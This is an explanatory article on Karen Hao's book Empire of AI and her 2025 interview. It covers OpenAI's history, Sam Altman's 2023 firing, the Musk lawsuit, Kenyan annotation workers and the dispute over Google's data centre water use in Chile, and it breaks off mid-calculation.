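# Karen Hao's 2025 Amanpour and Company interview on Empire of AI

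## The interview, its speakers and the book

In 2025 the American journalist Karen Hao discussed her book *Empire of AI* with Hari Sreenivasan on *Amanpour and Company*, an interview programme on American public television. PBS and the New York public broadcaster WNET launched the programme with CNN in September 2018, according to its PBS page. Christiane Amanpour hosts it, and Sreenivasan conducts many of its longer interviews. In 2026 he discussed AI again with Cal Newport, a computer scientist who thinks the heads of AI companies mislead the public when they warn of catastrophe from their own technology.

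Hao and Sreenivasan discussed the history of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman's leadership as its chief executive. They also discussed her argument that the AI industry is a new form of empire, and the labour and natural resources the industry consumes. Searches have not found a transcript, segment title or exact broadcast date, so the following account of her views draws on the book and her other interviews, each named. PBS did publish a full transcript of a different interview, conducted by Ali Rogin on 8 June 2025, as Rogin and Mufson's *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*. Hao also appeared on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* on 26 October 2025. That appearance is easy to mistake for the Amanpour interview because CNN is a partner in both programmes.

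Going by the clips that Amanpour and Company released in the early autumn of 2025, an interview on the programme usually runs a little over eighteen minutes. A guest can state the claims of a 400-page book in that time but can hardly present the support for them. This matters more than usual with Hao because her claims rest on very different kinds of support. Some draw on internal messages and people who were in the room, and others on visits to workers, water statistics, or a reading of colonial history, so a reader who accepts one claim has no particular reason yet to accept the next.

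### OpenAI, ChatGPT and artificial general intelligence

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, began as a research nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Most people know the company for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

In rough outline, training starts with software that cuts the text into short pieces, often words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. If *p* is the probability the model gave that piece, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks.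 Training repeats these adjustments an enormous number of times to reduce the average error.

After its initial training, a language model is good at continuing text but makes a poor assistant. Companies therefore pay people to write example answers and rate the model's own, work known as data annotation, and train the model further on the results. They also pay people for content moderation, which here means reading and classifying violent or sexual material so that filters can keep it out of the model's data or answers. Both kinds of work, which ChatGPT users don't see, are central to Hao's argument about labour.

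Scaling means improving models by training them with more data, more computing power and more parameters. OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that the prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, so that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same fraction. A company can therefore forecast, within limits, how much a bigger model will improve. Costs climb so fast because, on this curve, a second improvement of the same proportion takes ten times the computing power of the first, unless researchers find a more efficient method, as they regularly do. Computing power comes from data centres, buildings full of computers that use electricity and often water for cooling.

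Hao sees a business philosophy in this technical choice. She told Rogin and Mufson that OpenAI pursued growth at all costs, with models trained on "the entire internet" and on supercomputers that strain energy supplies. "The entire internet" is imprecise, because developers filter what they collect and leave a great deal out. But she is right about the overall direction, and right that it was a choice, since a company can use a power law to estimate what it would get for its money without being obliged to spend it.

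The stated purpose of the spending is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a proposed AI system that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of mental work. Definitions differ substantially. John Yang, introducing the PBS interview, described a theoretical AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition excludes unpaid work and allows exceptions within paid work, so a system could meet it without meeting Yang's.

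In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, part of a July 2025 holiday broadcast, Hao said that the concept of AGI is not "scientifically grounded" and that quasi-religious movements have grown up around AI in Silicon Valley. In *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, an episode of the business podcast Analyse Asia, she stressed that people in these movements sincerely believe they are on the way to "something akin to an AI god".

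The objection has some merit. Without an agreed test, a company can declare AGI near, reached or still far off as suits it, and outsiders have trouble proving it wrong. But companies can make real progress even if their goal is badly defined, and whether models are becoming more capable is a separate question that can be checked task by task. Hao's criticism applies much more to how companies justify themselves than to what their systems can do.

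Hao is not against AI as such. She told Rogin that the word "AI" is like "transportation", which covers bicycles, gas-guzzling trucks and rocket ships, each with its own purpose and trade-offs. She thinks the quest for AGI has the worst trade-offs because it aims at an "everything machine" that cannot do everything. People then trust it where they shouldn't, for instance with medical questions, and get misinformation. She would rather developers built models for one well-defined job, such as predicting the weather, discovering drugs, fitting renewable energy into the grid or spotting cancer early in an MRI scan. Developers can train these, she said, on very small data sets and very small computers.

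Part of her analogy has dated, and part was optimistic from the start. The general models available at the end of 2026 do a far wider range of work than those available in June 2025, so her complaint that they "can't do everything" is still true but weaker. Her favoured examples are also not all small, since AI weather models learn from decades of global records. The sounder part of the analogy is that each kind of AI should be judged on its own harms and benefits, so that the benefits of a cancer scan do not count in favour of a chatbot.

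### Karen Hao

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, with a minor in energy studies, and worked as an application engineer at a start-up spun out of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. She then moved into journalism, starting as a reporter and data scientist at the business site *Quartz*. From 2018 to 2022 she covered AI for *MIT Technology Review*, where she became senior editor for the subject. *The Wall Street Journal* hired her in 2022 to report on Chinese technology and society from Hong Kong, and she later wrote for *The Atlantic*.

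Her connection with OpenAI dates from her years at *Technology Review*. She told Rogin and Mufson that she was the first journalist to profile the company and that she spent three days inside it in August 2019. She chose that moment because OpenAI had just created its for-profit arm and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and she wanted executives and employees to explain what the mission now was. They insisted that nothing had changed. She was not convinced, and her book grew partly out of that visit. Few reporters were looking closely at OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so she has a basis for comparison that most later writers on the company lack.

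Hao was reporting critically on large technology companies before the book. In 2021 she published an investigation of Facebook describing how the company's drive for user engagement hindered its own teams working against misinformation. Facebook's leaders publicly attacked the article, while the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell defended it. In September 2024 she wrote in *The Atlantic* about Microsoft's sale of AI and cloud services to the fossil fuel industry. A month later she discussed that article and her attempts to track down the environmental effects of data centres on the technology podcast power on / power off, in the episode *'Everyone do a data center story' with Karen Hao*.

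According to her Penguin Random House biography, *Karen Hao*, she also co-created the Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series, which has trained thousands of journalists to cover AI, and co-hosts the BBC podcast *The Interface*. Hao has technical training, long familiarity with the subject and a settled and open point of view. That point of view is a reason to examine the evidence for each claim separately, but not to discount them all.

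### How Hao made the book

Penguin Press published *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* on 20 May 2025. A good part of the book is a company history, as the subtitle suggests, but Hao told Justin Hendrix in Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future* that she first wanted to tell how the AI industry was turning into a new form of empire. She said she had not expected to write so much about OpenAI, which became central as she worked out how to make that story feel real to readers. The book's opening similarly calls it "not a corporate book" and describes "a scientific ambition turned into an aggressive, ideological, money fueled quest".

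Hao had her thesis before she chose OpenAI as her case study. This is a common way to write a book of argument, and she had already reported for years on what she called AI colonialism when she started the book. But she picked OpenAI because it illustrates the thesis well, so her findings about it do not automatically apply to Google, Anthropic or the Chinese developers, however strong the documents are.

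The host of Downstream, an interview show from the British outlet Novara Media, said Hao conducted 300 interviews with 260 people for the book, including 150 interviews with 90 current and former OpenAI employees. She also had emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Squawk Pod's *Who is the real Sam Altman?* (2025), a CNBC podcast episode from the day the book was published, gives the total as more than 300 interviews and her time on the AI beat as seven years.

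Those figures mean that about a third of the people accounted for half the interviews. Hao spoke to OpenAI's current and former staff 1.7 times each on average, so she could go back to at least some of them to check one person's memory against another's or to show a document to someone who had been there. The other 170 or so people accounted for about 150 interviews, so either she spoke to some of them in groups or the figures are more approximate than they appear. The OpenAI chapters, at least, draw on a large number of sources by the standards of company journalism.

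OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book and Altman gave Hao no interview, so his side of events comes only from his public statements, messages and other people's recollections. (Altman also declined an interview request from PBS, as the network reported at the end of its 8 June broadcast.) The company's refusal probably also affected who talked to Hao. Current employees who spoke to her most likely did so without permission, and people who take that risk may be unhappier than the colleagues who kept quiet. Emails and Slack messages partly make up for this because people wrote them at the time, without a book in mind.

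Hao also reported outside the company, in countries including Kenya and Colombia, where she interviewed low-paid contract workers who had annotated data or moderated content for the AI industry. The written summary of Democracy Now!'s 4 June 2025 interview, *Empire of AI*, mentions her findings on the exploitation of workers in Kenya and on attempts to take large amounts of fresh water from communities in Chile. On air, Amy Goodman began with Hao's reporting on the AI industry, particularly Altman's OpenAI, then turned to the comparison with colonial powers.

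### Reception

*Empire of AI* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and the *Financial Times* named it a book of the year. Reviews were mostly favourable. Many critics read it alongside Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman that came out at almost the same time and drew on many of the same people. Tim Wu reviewed both books for *The New York Times* and found Hao's broader and more critical. Altman criticised Hao's book on social media.

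Deck (2025), reviewing the book for The Nation in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, focused on its larger argument that OpenAI's ambitions go beyond scale and market share to becoming a global force that rivals the colonial powers. The book could appeal both to readers who wanted a boardroom drama and to those who wanted an indictment of an industry, which may have helped its sales.

In March 2026, *Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle's nonfiction award for 2025, and in April it won the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism. Hao also received a 2026 Whiting Award, a prize for emerging writers, in nonfiction. Before these awards, she had already published a correction to the book's most serious known error, a water comparison that was off by a factor of a thousand.

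## Insiders and documents: OpenAI's history and Altman's leadership

Hao's history of OpenAI is harder to check and correct than a water figure because much of it depends on people's memories and the messages they sent each other at work. Within a year of publication, lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI were questioning several of the same people under oath. The testimony supports some parts of her account better than others.

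### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Because a nonprofit has no owners, the board controlled OpenAI and donors received no shares. Musk put in $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders promised to publish their research and to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

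Hao thinks Altman made OpenAI a nonprofit largely for what that could do for him. She told Democracy Now! that Google already employed much of the best research talent, and that Altman couldn't compete on money or on being first. A nonprofit with a compelling mission gave him another way to attract recruits and public goodwill. As evidence, she cites a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted the line that the most successful people "build religions" and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to start a company.

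The post shows that he had thought about missions as a source of power. But he wrote it two years before OpenAI existed, so it can't establish what he wanted in 2015. He could easily have seen the recruiting advantage and also believed in the mission. The founders' emails, which came out in the lawsuit, support a more favorable view of him. Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* described them to Sreenivasan in Amanpour and Company's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026). In 2015, when hardly anyone outside the field cared about AI, the founders wrote to each other about how privileged they felt to work together and how glad they were to build AI for the better. But people would be expected to express such feelings to a billionaire donor, so the emails are limited evidence of what he believed.

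Hao's claim about openness is better supported. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 in response to Musk's accusations. So the secrecy Hao noticed when she visited in 2019 did not depart from the original plan.

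The break with Musk began over money. According to Isaac's account of their version, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman realised around 2017 that training models might cost billions of dollars, not the millions or tens of millions they had expected, and concluded that a nonprofit no longer made much sense. Hao told Democracy Now! that Musk feels Altman used his name and money to set up OpenAI and gave him nothing in return.

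Testimony at the trial made Musk look less like a wronged donor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman said Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), when Musk was asked what would happen to that control when he died, he supposedly answered that maybe it should pass to his children. This account served Altman's interests, but Sutskever, who had once tried to get him fired and had much less reason to help him, also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". When Musk left in 2018, OpenAI lost its richest backer and the one founder who could plausibly have overruled Altman, who became chief executive the following year.

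In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. Investors could earn a capped return, while the nonprofit's board kept legal control. Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, didn't give it a seat on that board, but OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft for cash and computers. Hao's evidence for this period is unusually good because it includes her own visit to OpenAI. She published her profile of the company in 2020, and OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years.

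OpenAI's reason for wanting capital is fairly convincing. Its researchers were following a scaling curve that required more money than donors were likely to supply, and Musk assumed the same in his own proposals. Hao's best reply is that OpenAI chose to follow that curve. The need for capital also doesn't explain the secrecy or settle who should have had final authority once the investors had paid.

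### The Anthropic departures and ChatGPT

Hao divides OpenAI's believers in AGI into "boomers", who expect it to bring utopia, and "doomers", who fear it will destroy humanity. She told Democracy Now! that the two camps fought "relentlessly and aggressively" over how fast to build and release the technology. On this reading, the departures of 2020 and 2021 were a victory for the boomers. Dario Amodei, who led research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

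The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his questioning by Musk's lawyers on 1 October 2025, describes a quarrel over jobs. According to a memo Sutskever had written in 2023, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, which Sutskever thought unfair, though he admitted he did not know them precisely. Hao's two camps probably make the dispute look tidier than it was, since people can disagree about the fate of humanity and also compete for jobs.

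The departures removed some of the people best placed to slow Altman down, though the board kept its legal powers. Former director Helen Toner said in 2024 that the board was not told before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Microsoft's total investment, meanwhile, grew to $13 billion, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

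### Hao's portrait of Altman

Hao told Rogin and Mufson, "I really think OpenAI is a manifestation of Altman." She described him as a product of Silicon Valley who assumes that the world is a zero-sum, winner-takes-all game. She said his great talents are raising money and reading people, and one of her examples is Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that he announced beside President Trump in January 2025. Private investors such as the Japanese group SoftBank were to provide the money. Hao told Democracy Now! that Altman had "cleverly orchestrated" the event because Musk, who was suing him, had become close to the president. The announcement and the lawsuit are on record, but the connection between them is her inference, though a fairly natural one.

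Altman's critics say he uses the same gift to tell different people different things. Others reported this complaint before Hao did. Bajekal and Perrigo, profiling Altman for *TIME*, quoted unnamed people who said colleagues had repeatedly told him he was sometimes dishonest and let people feel he agreed with them when he did not. One of these sources also said that he was "not an evil genius" and that he cared about the mission and other people. Toner made the charge under her own name, saying in remarks reported by Fortune (2024) that all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

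Some of this may be ordinary conflict avoidance by Altman, who hates to disappoint anyone. In the deposition, Sutskever's example of a lie was that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he perceived that as lying. His own lawyer objected, the two lawyers argued, and Sutskever never answered.

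Altman rejects the description. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified in May 2026. He had responded to Hao's book a year earlier, before it was out, by writing on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about them, Keach Hagey's biography and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He added that some people were intent on twisting things, but did not name Hao or point to an error. Mashable's interview with Hao, *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), nonetheless treated the post as an attempt to discredit her book.

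Hao presents working without OpenAI's help as an advantage. She told The Nerve that when a company closes one door, "there will always be another one open". She thinks companies can too easily manage publications that depend on scoops.

### The firing

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted on a short video call to remove Altman. They were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The next day they told Altman, and then the public, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, but within hours he was fighting to be reinstated.

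More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back by the 22nd. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board. The old board had the legal power it needed, but the staff, many of whom held valuable stakes in the company, and Microsoft, which could hire them all, had more practical power.

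These events are well documented, but the directors' reasons for acting are more contested. According to Big Think's summary of the book's introduction, Hao attributes the firing to an ideological rift. Altman's side held that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to create AGI, while the other side feared that private capital would get in the way of AGI's intended purpose. In her trial testimony, Toner instead emphasised a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, and said there was no single cause. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about two days during the crisis, also said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

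Hao's detailed reporting is closer to Toner's version than her "boomers and doomers" framing suggests. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an extract from the book in *The Atlantic*, in which Sutskever told three directors that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button for AGI". According to the extract, the directors had also found Altman less than forthcoming on a range of issues, including a breach of procedure at the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Distrust seems to have been the immediate reason for the firing. The directors' beliefs about AGI help explain why they acted on it, since many boards tolerate an evasive chief executive as long as the company is growing.

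Two further details from Sutskever's deposition do favour Hao's ideological reading. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He didn't know which side had first proposed it. The talks ended almost immediately.

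### Sutskever under oath

The central document in the case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three independent directors in the autumn of 2023. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman knew of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman. His testimony on all these points firmly supports what Hao and others had reported from sources they mostly could not name.

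It also shows that much of the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from her, as did the claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and had first-hand knowledge, said in 2024 that he and his partners had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

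The memo's safety charge has a similar weakness. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board and the model GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. He said that talking to the people named in the memo "didn't occur to me."

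Murati may still have been right every time, and screenshots are better evidence than memories. But the ninety or so OpenAI insiders Hao interviewed can't count as ninety independent witnesses if many of them had heard the same stories from the same colleague. The agreement between Hao's account and Hagey's is weaker evidence for the same reason. It still has some value, because Hagey had Altman's cooperation and Hao did not, and both describe a chief executive whose closest colleagues had stopped trusting him.

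Sutskever is more believable because he had reason to soften his story. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Yet he maintained that he had believed Altman lied, and said he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode. His main regret was about method. He said that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation" and that the board had rushed its process because its members were inexperienced.

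Toner's position is more awkward because Altman was not alone in wanting her off the board. In remarks reported by Fortune, she said that after she co-published a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to push her out. Sutskever testified that he had found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and that he had at one point supported her removal himself. Toner had good reason to leave out Sutskever's support for removing her, but his testimony doesn't address her complaint that Altman lied.

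Insiders are good witnesses to what happened in a meeting, who fell out with whom and what they themselves believed. They are much less reliable about other people's motives, and those who talk to reporters often have a grievance or a reputation to protect. In the deposition, for example, a lawyer read Sutskever two sentences about him from an article by Hagey, to whom he had never spoken. He confirmed the first, which said he had been waiting for a board willing to replace Altman. He denied the second, which said he had expected employees to cheer, and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey, a careful reporter, had got his plan right but his expectations somewhat wrong. The scenes in *Empire of AI* that describe what someone was thinking are probably about as reliable.

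After the crisis, OpenAI commissioned an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the company's summary, the firm found in 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's firing and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published a full report. In 2026 the journalist Ronan Farrow, who praised both Hao's and Hagey's work, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that there had still been no definitive understanding of the affair.

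### The 2025 restructuring and Musk v. Altman

OpenAI changed its structure again before Musk's case came to trial. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The change removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest.

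OpenAI's nonprofit still exists and appoints the company's directors, so on paper it remains in control, although news reports often say that OpenAI converted from a nonprofit into a company. Altman told the court that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity", and the nonprofit's quarter of the business is worth a great deal, since the business was valued at $852 billion in May 2026. But it is doubtful that the nonprofit could use its control against the wishes of staff and investors, given that the last board to try lasted less than a week afterwards.

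Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the original mission to enrich themselves. He wanted Altman removed and money paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. His claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case.

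Musk had three years to sue. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. That fits the other founders' position that he knew their plans all along. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which Isaac thought too strong because the time limit was one of the main issues in the case.

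But the jurors never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Altman won without a finding that he had behaved well. The trial produced a large body of sworn evidence for Hao's history, but the court did not endorse her account. Her argument also differs from Musk's. He said that Altman had abandoned a sincere promise, whereas she suspects that the promise was partly a recruiting device from the beginning, a question the jury would not have been asked to decide.

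Musk said he would appeal, but Fortune (2026) quoted the judge as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Appeal courts seldom overturn a jury on a question of fact.

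## Field reporting and measurement: workers, water and electricity

Most of Hao's evidence about how AI harms people comes from outside OpenAI: workers in Nairobi, residents of a suburb of Santiago, and estimates of water and power use. Interviews and payslips can establish that a harm occurred and how, but not how large or widespread it is. That requires counting, which is where Hao made her worst mistake.

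### The Kenyan workers

A model trained on internet text can reproduce the worst of it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline days after its 2016 launch because it was producing hate speech, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast episode built on Hao's reporting. To avoid the same embarrassment, OpenAI built a filter, a separate AI system that checks text for forbidden material.

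To train a filter, people read thousands of passages and label each one, for instance as sexual or violent. The filter learns from the labels to classify text that nobody has read. These workers are both content moderators and data annotators.

Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled the passages. Perrigo interviewed four of them and saw payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

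OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, depending on seniority and performance. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Its top figure is 30 per cent of the fee, and Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid that much. By Perrigo's account, the most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned at most $1.44 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi then. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

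OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, which buys 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying another $10 an hour would have cost $160,000, a trivial sum for a company that had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre records that Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had defended low pay in the region by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". Better pay for a few dozen people could hardly have upset Nairobi's labour market, though the worry is reasonable for an employer of thousands.

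Hao interviewed three of the workers and identified them by name. Mophat Okinyi, who read sexual material, told her that the job made him withdraw from his wife and stepdaughter. One evening his wife asked him to bring home fish for dinner. He bought three pieces, one for each of them, and came home to find that his wife and stepdaughter had moved out. He also described insomnia, depression and panic attacks in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. His colleague Alex Kairu, who worked on the violence team, had such bad nightmares that he asked his brother to stay with him at night.

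Sama offered counselling, but Okinyi said the counsellors asked him questions like how his day had been. Sama told Perrigo that licensed therapists were available at any time, and told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had been unaware of the psychological effects. But it had paid the workers about $70 a month extra because the material was explicit, so it must have known the work was unpleasant. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. OpenAI also said it hadn't known how little of its fee reached the workers.

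Nobody examined these workers before and after the project, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk. Perrigo's four sources were anonymous, so some may be the same people Hao met. Still, the payslips largely establish what the workers were paid, neither company denied what they had to read, and the accounts of its effects agree closely. The work almost certainly harmed several people, but it is unknown how many of the others it harmed.

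Hao told Democracy Now! that this work was "an incredibly uncommon form of labor" and that AI companies use many other kinds of contract work. Much annotation is dull and harmless. Before OpenAI became a client, for example, Sama's staff outlined cars and traffic signs in photographs.

In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, then cancelled all its work for the company, saying that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Sama moved most of the labelling staff to projects without the monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that they had objected to losing the work because it let them provide for their families, though they wanted it to be safer and better paid.

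### Pay, lawsuits and organising since 2025

Later reporting suggests the problems outlasted Sama's contract with OpenAI. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company. He then worked a second shift impersonating a sex chatbot for customers who thought they were talking to software or to someone else. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements.

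Koebler writes that data labellers often earn a few dollars a day. Sama's junior staff made about $12 for a nine-hour shift on the OpenAI project, so some of the workforce may be considerably worse off than the people in Hao's book. But Koebler's figure is a reporter's summary, not a wage survey. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions, has examined Sama more systematically and lists changes the company made.

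Most of the lawsuits concern Facebook, for which Sama also moderated content. The plaintiffs in one case allege that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour, an allegation Sama called inaccurate. Facebook's owner, Meta, argues that it never employed the moderators and that a Kenyan court cannot rule on a foreign company, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A Kenyan judge rejected the jurisdiction argument in April 2023, and Meta lost an appeal in 2024, allowing 185 moderators to take their case over mass dismissals to trial. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that a further group is seeking the equivalent of 120 million shillings each.

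These cases make Hao's description of moderation more credible, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The Facebook moderators were mainly protecting the users of a social network, often from images and video, so their numbers can't be used to estimate how many people were harmed by work on chatbots. Still, the workers see a common cause, and in May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union.

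Sama may no longer exist to pay any damages. It announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November 2026 it was liquidating its assets and blamed lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). A supporter of outsourcing could say that litigation has destroyed the jobs it was supposed to improve. Equidem, a labour-rights group, blames Meta in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accusing it of cutting ties to evade accountability.

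Either way, whether the client is liable now matters much more to the workers. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*. Others are pursuing parent companies. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on the outsourcing company Teleperformance over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary, according to allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026).

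Thirty-five tech workers petitioned against a Kenyan bill they considered too friendly to investors. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, they said the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

### Google's data centre in Chile

In 2019, when Chile was nine years into a severe drought, Google sought approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that a local water group, MOSACAT, read all 347 pages of the company's environmental filing and found that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second.

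Hao told Democracy Now! that Cerrillos was unusual because it still had a public water supply, while most of Chile's water had been privatised under the dictatorship. Activists took leaflets door to door and argued that Google was offering nothing in return for the water. They believed it would not even pay taxes locally. Google sent representatives from California who spoke only English. The dispute eventually reached the Chilean government, which set up round tables where residents, officials and companies could discuss data centres.

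Google halted the project in 2024 after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, according to Undark (2025). The order is good evidence that the residents had a serious case, and it does not depend on the incorrect comparison that made the episode famous.

The book originally said that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of Cerrillos. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that this was physically absurd. Andy Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and claims no expertise in water, but checking the figure requires only arithmetic. Hao had put the residents' consumption at 5,097,946 litres a year. Divided among 88,000 people and 365 days, that is about 0.16 litres each a day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing.

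The figure was in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. Residents had therefore used about 5.1 billion litres, or 159 litres each per day, which is plausible for a city. Google's 169 litres a second comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year, so the calculation changes as follows:

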